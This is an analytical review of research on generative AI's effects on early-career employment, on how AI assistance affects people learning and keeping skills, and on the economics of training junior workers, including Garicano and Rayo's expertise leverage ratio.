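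This is a good argument against the view that nothing happened except a correction, but weaker evidence that AI started something new. The relative decline averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and 0.40 points a month from then until June 2026, so it was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before. The end of the boom may have caused the early part and AI the later part, with similar speeds by coincidence. But the figures would also fit a single slow cause that began before generative AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves list remote work and disrupted schooling among the possible causes.

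### What national surveys show

The payroll sample is not nationally representative, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the survey, where the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain.

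Most of the difference between the payroll data and the survey comes from a few sectors. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young employment growing 24.5 points faster in the most exposed jobs, while the payroll data show a small shortfall. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, after revising its estimates of immigration, which makes head counts hard to compare across years. Counting respondents without weights increases the survey's gap to 4.7 points, still far below the payroll figure. Both sources show the decline in private white-collar industries, but applying the payroll percentages to the whole country would exaggerate the national decline.

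Unemployment figures show even less. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to look at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026. New graduates are looking for work in these months, and the group's unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu found that the rate had not risen significantly from previous summers, either on its own or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

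Small samples partly explain such a null result. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates in the labour force each summer, and 8% are unemployed. The difference between two summers then has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data fell by only 2%, so even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the rate would have risen by roughly two points, which a survey of that size could miss. The unemployment rate also doesn't capture graduates who end up in worse jobs, such as someone who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop.

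The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* similarly concludes that AI is probably not the main cause of rising unemployment among young people. Over the past three years, unemployment has risen both for those with degrees and for those without, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. In another article in the series, Economic Policy Institute researchers blame a low rate of hiring across the economy. That is a sensible explanation of why young people in general are struggling, but it doesn't explain why exposed and less exposed occupations diverged.

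The newest national figures, from November 2026, also leave the cause uncertain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The shortfall could have many causes, and the researchers mention interest rates and excessive hiring in the pandemic. They also found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

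### Comparing occupations and comparing firms

Most studies so far compare occupations by their exposure to AI. They can detect effects on firms that have not yet adopted AI, such as hiring cuts made in anticipation, but they also attribute to AI any other changes that affected the same occupations at the same time. The alternative is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. The two approaches have given different answers in two European countries.

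Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds that most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives and that workers reported benefits. Yet it finds no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and rules out effects larger than 2%. The 2025 version reported the same for early-career jobs. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Humlum and Vestergaard did see young workers' employment decline in Denmark, but found that AI adoption was not driving it.

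These Danish results are good evidence that chatbots had not changed the pay or hours of people who already had jobs. They are less informative about people firms never hired, since a survey of workers cannot reach them. Totals for a whole workplace would reflect the missing recruits, but young people are a small part of most workplaces. If a tenth of staff are in their early twenties and a firm cuts that group by 15%, its total hours fall by 1.5%, which is within the 2% margin. The data also end in late 2024, and in Sweden the decline among young workers sped up in 2024 and 2025. The Danish study by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, which ran to late 2025, found that small firms that adopted AI had hired less.

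French data show a similar split. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI*, an October article from the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Both results could easily be true, because young recruits are only part of total employment. Neither result settles whether AI caused the fall in hiring.

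Adoption studies are also hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already be growing, shrinking or reorganising. Surveys and job advertisements identify adopters only roughly. Non-adopters are also a poor comparison if their competitors' use of AI affects them. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 juniors. One adopts AI and needs 20% fewer juniors per audit, but its lower prices win it 25% more audits, all of them from the other firm. The adopter still has 100 juniors and its rival now needs 75. Comparing the two would suggest that AI is good for junior employment, although together they employ 25 fewer juniors than before.

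Comparisons between occupations can also overstate job losses. If a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer becomes a sales assistant, exposed occupations lose a worker and less exposed ones gain one, so the gap between them grows by more than the number of jobs lost.

Combining the two designs removes some of these problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP hides its clients' names, so they couldn't be matched with records of who uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger came closest by comparing juniors with seniors inside adopting firms. That rules out firm-wide causes, such as a fall in sales, but not a decision that affects only juniors. For example, a firm that stopped recruiting trainees because they were hard to supervise remotely might well also have hired someone to build AI tools.

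## How AI assistance affects learning and keeping a skill

Young people who find work in exposed occupations, and students preparing for them, now do much of their practice with AI available. A beginner may never acquire a skill because the tool does the work that would have taught it. An expert may lose a skill through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. Doctors often call this deskilling, a term that economists use for jobs, not people. Researchers can detect a failure to learn by comparing learners who had the tool with learners who did not. They have to detect skill decay by testing the same people without the tool, before and after they got used to it.

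### Why effort and mistakes teach

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what the person can still do later and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts this in symbols. Let Y be the work a person produces with the tool, K₀ what the person can do alone beforehand, and K₁ what the person can do alone after a period of using it. Learning is

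ΔK = K₁ − K₀

AI assistance can raise workers' output while their skills stay the same or decline. The productivity experiments with support agents and programmers mostly measured output, as does an employer who judges trainees by what they produce.

Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, a pattern that the psychologist Robert Bjork called "desirable difficulties". Suppose a trainee bookkeeper spends an hour hunting for a $90 difference and finds that someone typed 1,560 as 1,650. The trainee may notice that swapping two neighbouring digits always leaves a difference divisible by nine, and check for this next time. A trainee whose software flags the entry finishes sooner but learns little about where errors come from. Manu Kapur, who studies learning through failure, found that people who struggled with an unfamiliar problem before receiving instruction understood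 it better than people who received instruction first.

Struggling with a problem does little good without feedback, because someone who never finds out that an answer was wrong may practise the mistake. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI gave some of them specific directions for improving their work and others only prompts to reflect on it. Students given directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given prompts, who often did nothing. An assistant can therefore also give beginners too little help.

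### A school trial of two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic and students worked through practice problems. They then took an exam on very similar problems with no books or devices. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

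The researchers varied only what students could use during the practice period. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, and a third group had a tutor version of GPT-4. The tutor version had solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows the average scores out of 100 that the estimates imply.

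| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The tutor version's hints prevented this harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than the control group, despite doing more than twice as well in practice.

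The researchers concluded that students learned less with the plain chatbot mainly because they asked it for solutions instead of working them out. The chatbot also made many mistakes. In a working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers report asking it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. Students did much worse in practice on the problems where it often reasoned wrongly, but these errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. If the researchers' conclusion is correct, a chatbot that is always right would cause the same problem, and today's models get far more school mathematics right than GPT-4 did.

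Students with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores in the practice sessions, much as AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak support agents, but the spread in the exam was no smaller than usual.

### Programmers learning a new library

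School pupils may have little interest in the material, so a test on working adults is useful. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half had a GPT-4o assistant that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

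The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI. That is about 15% of the available marks, though the paper reports 17%, and about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. A typical programmer ran into three errors while working without AI, compared with one while working with it. Some of these errors arise only when someone misunderstands how Trio works, and the people who had to fix them learned the concepts the quiz tested.

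Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio, so the result applies to experienced staff learning a new tool at least as much as to new recruits.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time, minutes | Quiz score |
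|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

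The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. That looks like a large gain for the extra time, but the groups were tiny and people chose their own way of working. More curious or more able programmers may ask better questions and would have scored well anyway. Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which suggests that understanding was what mattered.

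Shen and Tamkin expect learning to fall further when agents write whole programs, because users have even less to do, but their study could not test this.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also counted how often people gave up. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the right answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

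| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who could not solve basic problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying from the AI, so more weak participants stayed in that group. The second experiment tested participants before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

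In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, which never had AI and solved 77%. The 12% who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. The assistant can hardly have caused their higher score, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined. Similar selection probably exaggerates the harm AI did to those who mainly asked for answers.

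Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. That is plausible, but participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and had just lost the AI's help without warning, and either might have made them less willing to work on fractions. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect could have faded within hours.

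### When assistance teaches

Some experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI gained a full standard deviation, and those who studied with it gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more on a test taken without AI. A smaller advantage remained a week later. According to Fan, the trial had 211 participants, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked for explanations. People who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

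Two experiments on novice programmers also had conflicting results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well as others on later tests without it, and slightly but not significantly better after a week. Their training had alternated between writing code with the generator and modifying code by hand. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students tried to recall a line from the program they had just submitted. Of those who had worked alone, 85% did so accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

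The largest gain in Fan's review comes from a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. An AI evaluated their attempts and guided them but did not respond for them. Most measures improved by about one standard deviation.

These results are fairly consistent if learning depends on who does the thinking. People tend to learn more when they attempt the task themselves and the AI explains or criticises, and less when it supplies the answer. Fan warns that this is not yet established. Only three of the trials in that review randomly assigned the kind of help people received. In the others, people chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation could explain part of the pattern.

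Using AI as a teacher also takes some skill. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 people about how they learn new skills. Freelancers used AI to turn a large subject into a study plan that fitted around paid work, but found its advice generic and spent a lot of time checking it. Checking is hard for people who are still learning the subject, and most freelancers have no senior colleague to ask.

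### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence on skill decay from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate without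 AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Every doctor in the study got AI at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the fall in detection. The later patients were more often men, which should have raised detection, but also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. However, the researchers did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had been referred, and the reason for referral affects how likely a patient is to have adenomas.

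Three months is also a short time to lose an ability that took decades to build. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any decline was in finding less dangerous growths. A lapse in attention would matter to patients as much as a loss of skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

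A Norwegian trial designed to test whether using AI improves or erodes doctors' own skills found neither effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

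| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly from before AI to after it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. But the Norwegian measure ignores growths under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detecting the smallest ones. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

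The inexperienced doctors gained nearly eight points while the software pointed out polyps for them, but after months of practice with it, they were not measurably better at finding polyps themselves. The tutor version of the Turkish chatbot had a similar result.

Aviation faced this problem long before generative AI. Bastani and colleagues note that reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots limit their use of it, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The recommendation shows that the regulator took skill decay seriously, but not how much skill pilots had lost. Airlines can follow such advice by scheduling manual flying. Hospitals could similarly have doctors work some days without AI, but the Polish doctors already did this and their detection rate still fell.

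### Trainees with nothing to do

A tool can also stop beginners from learning even if they never use it. In surgery, residents (doctors training to be surgeons) traditionally learn by operating beside an experienced surgeon. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane contrasts two prostate operations involving a resident he calls Kristen. In the first, an open operation, she and the senior surgeon both had their hands inside the patient for most of two hours, and she led much of the work. In the second, six months later, the senior surgeon controlled a robot from a console several metres away and could do everything himself. A resident in that position was lucky to operate for 15 minutes in four hours, and only on the easiest parts.

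The surgeon had good reasons, since a beginner would make more mistakes and work more slowly, keeping the patient under anaesthetic longer. But when Kristen began operating independently, a three-hour procedure took her seven hours, and her patient lost about ten times as much blood as one of her mentor's would have. Her chief of surgery told Beane that most surgeons using robots lacked the skill they should have, and suggested that watching operations was not enough to learn to perform them.

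Some residents did become competent by unofficial means, such as specialising early, rehearsing on simulators and operating with little supervision. This route depends on a trainee's persistence and luck, and it carries risks for patients.

AI may be taking over work that junior software engineers learn from. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they now used AI to do the minor bug fixes, routine coding and documentation they used to give to juniors. One start-up founder had let many juniors go the previous year and noticed no effect on output. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes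 at large firms may protect beginners' work, though one dissenting interview can't establish that.

The students described losing practice even before they had jobs. One wanted to do assignments without AI but gave up because grades were relative and everyone else was getting nearly perfect scores with ChatGPT. The same student got equal grades in two similar courses but felt they had progressed much more in the one they completed without AI. Several students said they no longer knew what bad solutions looked like, and a senior engineer independently said that knowing how work should not be done is what makes someone senior.

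These are impressions from 14 people whom Yu and Moon recruited through their own contacts, and none of the eight juniors had started a permanent job. Interviews like these are useful for learning how practice disappears, but they cannot show how often it does. The impressions are consistent with the programmers' experiment, in which people who encountered fewer errors were worst at debugging.

### Evidence over months and years

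Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while a junior takes years to become a senior. Some longer-term evidence points the same way. Fan cites a trial with 120 participants in which those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems AI could solve. Their results improved on unsupervised tests but got worse on supervised ones.

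*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs that AI was doing the work tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had qualified for two elite contests that forbid AI. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached the university contest, those whose habits shifted more towards AI did better without it. One possible explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise more, while weaker ones use it to practise less. But the study only observed what people chose to do. Codeforces also does not stop users from getting AI help in its own contests, so its ratings may overstate some people's skill.

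Students and competitive programmers are not much like trainee accountants in a firm. Fan found no study that connects, on any meaningful scale, how individuals use a general-purpose assistant to what they can later do alone. The Norwegian doctors are one of the few groups of professionals researchers have followed for more than a year. The outages in the customer support study gave brief, noisy evidence of what agents could do alone, and it was mildly encouraging. For trainees in law, accounting or software, nobody yet knows whether a loss measured after an hour grows, fades or stops mattering after several years of work.

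### Whether a lost skill matters

One reply is that people have always let tools take over skills, and that losing a skill matters only if the tool fails, is unavailable or needs checking. Few accountants can add a long column of figures by hand as fast as a Victorian clerk could, and their clients are no worse off.

Colonoscopy allows a rough calculation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. Suppose that doctors used to AI really do detect 6.0 points less when it is off, and that AI is on for a share s of examinations. The average change in detection is

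8.1 × s − 6.0 × (1 − s)

which is positive if s is above 43%. With AI on for 80% of examinations, detection rises by 5.3 points overall, even though the remaining patients are worse off. On these numbers, the sensible response to skill decay is to use AI more, not less. The answer depends heavily on the size of the gain, though. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, and for doctors like them any decay would be a pure loss.

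An employer can buy a backup for a tool that fails, but it is harder to replace a person who can spot the occasional errors of a tool that is usually right. In the experiment with Trio, AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they would need to catch AI's mistakes. Some checking can be automated, and AI's error rate keeps falling, but METR's study of software maintainers found that passing the automatic tests is often not enough, so human judgement still adds a good deal for now.

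Experts who use AI are probably in a better position than beginners who do. A senior engineer who no longer writes much code has years of experience to judge it by, as the start-up founder in Yu and Moon's interviews pointed out about his own generation. A beginner who never wrote much may be unable to write code or judge it. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them.

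So the reply is convincing for skills that nothing else depends on, but much weaker for skills that people need before they can learn harder ones. Accountants learned to read accounts without adding columns by hand, so that skill turned out not to be a necessary step. Experiments have not yet shown whether writing code, drafting contracts or reconciling ledgers by hand is a necessary step, because none has followed beginners long enough to see whether those who skipped the simple work could later do the difficult work.

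## Who pays for junior workers' training, and how AI changes the bargain

Teaching a beginner costs money, because beginners work slowly, make mistakes and take up the time of the people who check their work. Even if drafting contracts by hand is a necessary step towards becoming a good lawyer, somebody has to pay for those hours. Trainees have usually paid much of the cost by doing simple work for less than it was worth to their employer, but generative AI can now do a lot of that work.

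### Becker's training problem

The economist Gary Becker divided skills into two kinds. General skills, such as reading a balance sheet, are as useful to other employers as to the one that taught them. Specific skills, such as knowing one company's filing system, are useful only at that company.

Suppose a trainee accountant produces $60,000 of work in the first year, and training costs the firm $25,000, mostly in senior colleagues' time. Once trained, the accountant produces $100,000 a year. If the skill is general, rival firms will offer up to $100,000, so the firm has to match them or lose the accountant. Either way it never gets its $25,000 back. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, concluded that firms would provide general training only if they bore none of the cost. The trainee has to pay, and can do so by accepting lower wages at the start:

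pay during training = trainee's output − cost of training

pay after training = trained worker's output

In this example the skill is general, and the trainee earns $35,000 in the first year and $100,000 afterwards. If the skill were useful only at the firm that taught it, rivals would offer only $60,000. The firm could then pay the trained accountant $75,000 and keep the other $25,000 every year, so it would be willing to pay for the training.

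Becker did not think general training would be scarce as a result, because trainees get the whole benefit and so have good reason to buy the right amount, provided they can afford it. But the first formula can give a negative wage. If software can do the trainee's first-year work for $5,000, firms will no longer value that work at $60,000, and the trainee would have to pay the firm $20,000 for the job.

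Firms that train workers risk losing them to other employers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Other employers were more likely to hire away younger engineers there who had sat near experienced colleagues.

### Why some employers pay anyway

If Becker were completely right, pay would track output minus training costs each year. *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* (1988) tested this for jobs that reportedly taught skills useful at other firms. In the first two years, output net of training costs grew four to five times as fast as pay. Employers were therefore overpaying recruits at first, relative to what they produced, and presumably recovering the money later. Some of the skills were probably less transferable than reported, but the study concluded that this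 explained only part of the gap.

Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, offer an explanation for why firms pay for general training. Becker assumed that trained workers could immediately get another job that paid their full value. In practice, finding another job takes time, there may be few suitable employers nearby, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well someone has been trained. A firm can therefore pay its trained workers less than the value of what they produce and keep some of the return on their general training.

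A firm gains from training workers only if the gap between their output and their pay widens as they become more skilled, which economists call wage compression. In the table, the firm gains only in the first case.

| | Untrained: output and pay | Trained: output and pay | Firm's yearly gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed wages | $60,000 and $55,000 | $100,000 and $85,000 | $10,000 |
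| Constant gap | $60,000 and $55,000 | $100,000 and $95,000 | Nothing |

When wages are compressed, training raises a worker's output more than their pay, and the firm recovers $25,000 of training costs in two and a half years if the worker stays. Lambert and Schindler's model of remote work relies on the same kind of gap between output and pay.

When AI makes experts more productive, employers have a reason to keep training people only if they keep some of the extra output. Competition for experts can take that share away. *The AI Becker problem*, a post in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, mentions pay packages of up to $100 million for senior AI researchers. A firm that expects rivals to bid like that for its best people has little reason to pay for their training. Accountants and solicitors seldom attract such bids, so labour-market frictions probably still protect a good deal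 of training in ordinary professions.

### Paying for training with work

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) explains how firms can provide general training even without frictions. In its model, an expert teaches a novice who has no money, cannot borrow, and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The novice cannot credibly promise to pay later, because once fully trained they would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can measure how much knowledge they received.

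If an expert taught a novice everything on the first day, the novice would leave the next day, so the expert teaches a little at a time. The novice stays to learn more and works in exchange for the training. The employer benefits from slowing the training down, so the novice stays a trainee for much longer than learning requires.

The 2013 working version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* works out how long training lasts. The argument is easiest to follow in continuous time. A fully trained worker produces F a year, the yearly interest rate is r, and training takes n years. A novice with m years of training left can already produce f a year.

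- If the novice leaves now, they produce f a year for ever, which is worth f/r today.
- If the novice stays, they hand over their output for m years and then keep F a year for ever, which is worth (F/r) × e^(−rm) today.

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718, which comes up whenever something grows by continuous compounding. At 10% interest, for example, money grows e-fold in ten years. The expert teaches just enough to make the two options equal, so

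f = F × e^(−rm)

As m shrinks, the novice's output grows at the interest rate. A later year's output is therefore larger, but the expert also has to wait longer for it, and the two effects cancel. Seen from the start, every year's output is worth F × e^(−rn), and the whole deal is worth

value to the expert = n × F × e^(−rn)

Making n years of training slightly longer increases the number of payments in proportion 1/n. It also shrinks every payment in proportion r, the interest rate, because a novice with a longer wait ahead will stay only if they know less to begin with. These effects balance when n = 1/r. At 10% interest, training lasts ten years. The novice's output grows e-fold in that time, so it starts at F/e, or about 37% of full output F.

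Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule. The expert gives away enough knowledge to produce the first 37% (1/e), since a novice who can do nothing has no work to offer in return, and trades the rest for work. The interest rate doesn't affect this starting point, but people who discount the future less have longer apprenticeships. The predicted lengths shouldn't be taken literally, since they are very sensitive to the interest rate. At a rate of 20%, which may be realistic for a young person with no savings, the predicted training takes five years.

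Unlike the basic model, the one in Fudenberg and Rayo's *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2019) distinguishes between menial and skilled work. In it, apprentices compensate the expert for training by accepting low wages and working inefficiently long hours. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Rayo attributes the dullness of much of this work to the slow pace of training. The novice spends a long time without much useful knowledge, and the only valuable tasks available in that period are those that need little of it, such as chopping vegetables or drawing blood. Rayo argues that this explanation fits better than the idea that employers are testing recruits, since a test would use difficult tasks. The model also predicts that training will get longer if regulators limit trainees' hours, as American medical regulators did in 2003.

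### A new associate's billable hours

The arrangement is unusually easy to see in law firms because they charge by the hour. Garicano notes in Silicon Continent that a firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. These fees cover the associate's salary and training.

Suppose an associate bills 2,000 hours a year at $500, which brings in $1 million. Salary, office space and senior lawyers' time cost the firm $600,000, so it makes $400,000 a year while the associate learns. Now suppose that 1,200 of those hours are document review, and that clients stop paying for 90% of them because software does the work. The firm loses 1,080 billable hours, worth $540,000, and its $400,000 profit becomes a $140,000 loss.

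The associate may be learning as much as before and may be just as good a lawyer in ten years, but the firm has lost the income that made it worth waiting. It could find the associate other work, though the software can probably also do anything a first-year lawyer does well.

### The expertise leverage ratio

Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to their model in *Training in the Age of AI*. In this version, AI does all the work that requires less than a certain level of knowledge, so a novice below that level has no useful work to offer in exchange for training. AI may also make fully trained people more productive.

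The expertise leverage ratio compares the two:

R = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

Garicano and Rayo's main result is that if R is above e, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. The 1/e rule makes it fairly easy to see why. The expert wants the novice to start at F/e and grow e-fold. If the floor is below F/e, the novice was going to start above it anyway, and AI leaves the schedule as it was. If the floor is above F/e, a novice at the old starting point produces nothing that AI can't. The novice has to start at the floor, which leaves room for output to grow only R-fold. At interest rate r, that takes ln(R)/r years, which is less than 1/r. The expert has less knowledge to sell, so training gets shorter, and the deal is worth

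value to the expert = floor × ln(R)/r

The table uses an interest rate of 10%, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. The last column is the value of the trainee's work to the firm at the start of training, before any costs.

| | Floor, per year | Graduate's output, per year | R | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | None | 100 | n/a | 10 | 368 |
| Weak AI | 25 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 368 |
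| Better AI | 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
| Much better AI | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| Better AI that also helps experts | 50 | 150 | 3 | 10 | 552 |
| Much better AI that also helps experts | 80 | 150 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 503 |

With a floor of 25, the ratio is 4 and the career is safe. When the floor rises to 50, the ratio drops to 2 and training shortens by about three years. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the same thing happening at a law firm. Associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish training sooner, and the firm earns less from them overall.

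However, the firm loses only 6% at a ratio of 2, so there is no sudden change at e. Whether firms stop training depends on what it costs them to take someone on. Suppose recruiting, supervising and putting up with a beginner's mistakes costs $200,000. The firm then makes $168,000 before AI and $147,000 with a floor of 50, so it keeps hiring. With a floor of 80 it would lose $21,000, so it stops. If taking someone on costs $350,000, the firm was barely making money before AI and stops as soon as the floor reaches 50. Garicano (2025) also says, in the lecture slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, that a collapse is most likely where onboarding is expensive.

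A ratio below e isn't necessarily bad for the firm either. In the last row the ratio is 1.9, yet the firm gets more out of training than it did before AI, because graduates now produce 50% more. The rule of e is a guarantee only for careers above the threshold, so the result for careers below it has to be calculated.

### Measuring the ratio

Nobody has yet estimated the ratio for a real profession. Garicano said on a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group, that his paper with Rayo is theoretical and that they were inviting others to measure the ratio. He agreed with his interviewer's worry that an estimate would be out of date within three years.

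The definition of the ratio has also changed. The first version of *Training in the Age of AI* divides a graduate's output by what AI produces alone, and the later version divides it by the output of a novice who can just beat AI. Suppose AI produces 40 alone, a novice who can correct its worst mistakes produces 50, and a graduate produces 120. The ratio is then 3 under the first definition, which is safe, but only 2.4 under the second, which isn't. The later definition seems to me a better measure of what the trainee can offer in exchange for training, but it is harder to use, since a firm would have to identify the novice who only just outperforms its software.

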